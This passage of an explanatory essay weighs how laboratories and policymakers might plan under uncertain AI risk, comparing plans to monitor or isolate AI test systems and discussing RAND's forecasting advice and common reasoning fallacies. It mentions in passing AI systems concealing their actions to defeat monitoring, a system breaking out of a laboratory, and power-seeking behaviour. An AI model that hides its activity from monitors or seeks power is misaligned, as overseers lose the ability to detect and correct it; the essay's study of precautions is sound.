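So the support for the premise still matters, even though the possible damage is 50 times the cost of the precaution. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 5 per cent requires evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear if the premise is true as if it is false. A break-in by a similar system at another laboratory could easily meet that standard, but a new version of an old argument probably couldn't, because people can produce one whether or not the premise is true.

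The calculation requires only a judgement about whether the probability is above 2.5 per cent, not an exact figure. That helps with Katzav's worry about false precision, but only if the planner can make that judgement. Where a probability comes from may also matter. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin even odds after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives even odds to two obscure teams that have never met. One more flip would hardly change the statistician's estimate, but watching the teams train might change the pundit's. When an estimate comes from ignorance, planners have more to gain from gathering information and keeping their options open.

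### Plans that survive several futures

Robust decision making is a method for planners who cannot say whether the probability is 0.5 or 5 per cent. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND. It begins with possible plans instead of a forecast:

1. Simulate each plan in a large number of futures, varying the uncertain premises across their plausible ranges.
2. Find the conditions under which each plan does badly.
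3. Change the plans to cope with those conditions, and compare them again.
4. Prefer a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

Betz calls this a systematic form of "hypothetical retrospection", which means judging a decision by imagining how it would look in hindsight after each possible outcome.

In the example, the laboratory could also spend half a million dollars on monitoring and isolate its systems only after a warning. Suppose this plan would cost a total of 32.5 million dollars if the premise is true. The table shows each plan's cost in millions of dollars, including damage.

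| Plan | Premise false | Premise true | Expected cost at 0.5% | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Monitor, then isolate after a warning | 0.5 | 32.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Isolate now | 2 | 22 | 2.1 | 3 | 6 |

Monitoring is the cheapest plan at 5 per cent and close to the cheapest at the other two probabilities, so a planner who cannot choose between the three probabilities has a good reason to pick it. But if the warning comes too late, the laboratory pays for the monitoring and still suffers the full damage, a total of 100.5 million. At a probability of 5 per cent, monitoring beats immediate isolation only if warnings come in time in roughly three cases out of four. That they would come in time is another theoretical premise, and scenarios in which AI systems conceal what they are doing rest on the opposite premise.

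### Forecasts, triggers and RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues apply a similar approach to AGI in their 2026 RAND report. RAND says language models did the primary drafting, so the report is better read for its arguments than as independent expert testimony.

It mainly advises using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of building a plan around one date. It also recommends forecasts that depend on what people do. Officials who know only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell whether a particular action would change that chance. In the laboratory example, the estimate that isolation prevents 80 per cent of the damage matters as much as the probability of the premise, but forecasters are seldom asked for such estimates.

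Sarma and colleagues want planners to agree in advance on observable signs that should make them reassess, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They warn against treating these signs as trip wires that set off an automatic response, because AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without much change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define beforehand, and people dispute what they mean once they are crossed.

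That caution is sensible for broad policy, where the right response depends on circumstances, but it goes too far for a narrow danger. In the example, relying on monitoring carries little risk only because the laboratory will isolate its systems after a warning. Managers who have promised only to reassess can always find a reason to wait.

The right moment to act also differs by subject. Security measures should match what a system has been shown to do, and be in place before its developer releases it. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are observed, but governments would have to build retraining programmes and set money aside years earlier. Other investments, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems, are useful on almost any timeline. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these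 preparations will not be ready in time.

The stress tests they recommend for influential forecasting models should be run by people independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict. Besides checking the inputs, the testers would construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. The errors that an outside critic found in the AI 2027 model suggest that such tests would be worth funding.

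### Uncertainty is not safety, and high stakes are not evidence

A lack of examples can be good evidence against a danger, but only if examples should have appeared by now. Some people plan as if a danger were not real simply because nobody has shown that it is. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) counts neglecting relevant possibilities among the typical mistakes in using scenarios. Suppose a planner gives a premise a 5 per cent probability. If a true premise had only a 10 per cent chance of producing an example by now, finding none lowers the planner's figure to 4.5 per cent, and isolating the test systems is still worth the money. If that chance was 90 per cent, the figure falls to about 0.5 per cent, and isolation is no longer worthwhile. The 2023 dispute about power-seeking was largely about which of these cases applied.

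The opposite error is to treat the size of a possible disaster as evidence that it will happen. Higher stakes can justify acting at a lower probability. If a breach would cost 10 billion dollars instead of 100 million, isolation would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.025 per cent, but the higher cost would not make the breach more likely. Someone who moves from "this would be terrible" to "this is coming" has dropped the "if" in the way that Nordmann described.

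If the stakes are large enough, almost any premise can justify almost any precaution, including precautions that conflict. For example, one person may want to slow AI development because people might lose control of it, while another wants to speed it up because a hostile state might develop advanced AI first. Hansson's remedy, which Betz discusses, is to check whether the alternative could lead to an equally bad outcome. If it could, neither side can settle the question by citing the disaster it fears, and they have to compare the evidence for the two premises. They should also compare the drawbacks of the precautions. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and that people easily overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted.

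Hadshar interviewed a researcher who said the best objection they had heard from intelligent critics was that accepting this kind of argument about AI would also mean believing many other people who say things that sound crazy. The researcher agreed that the evidence was weaker than policymakers usually rely on. Since then, real systems have shown behaviour of a kind that the argument about power-seeking predicted, and most alarming theories lack such evidence. This is enough to justify isolating AI systems during tests, but it is much weaker support for expensive policies that depend on the last two rows of the table, where the premise still rests on theory.
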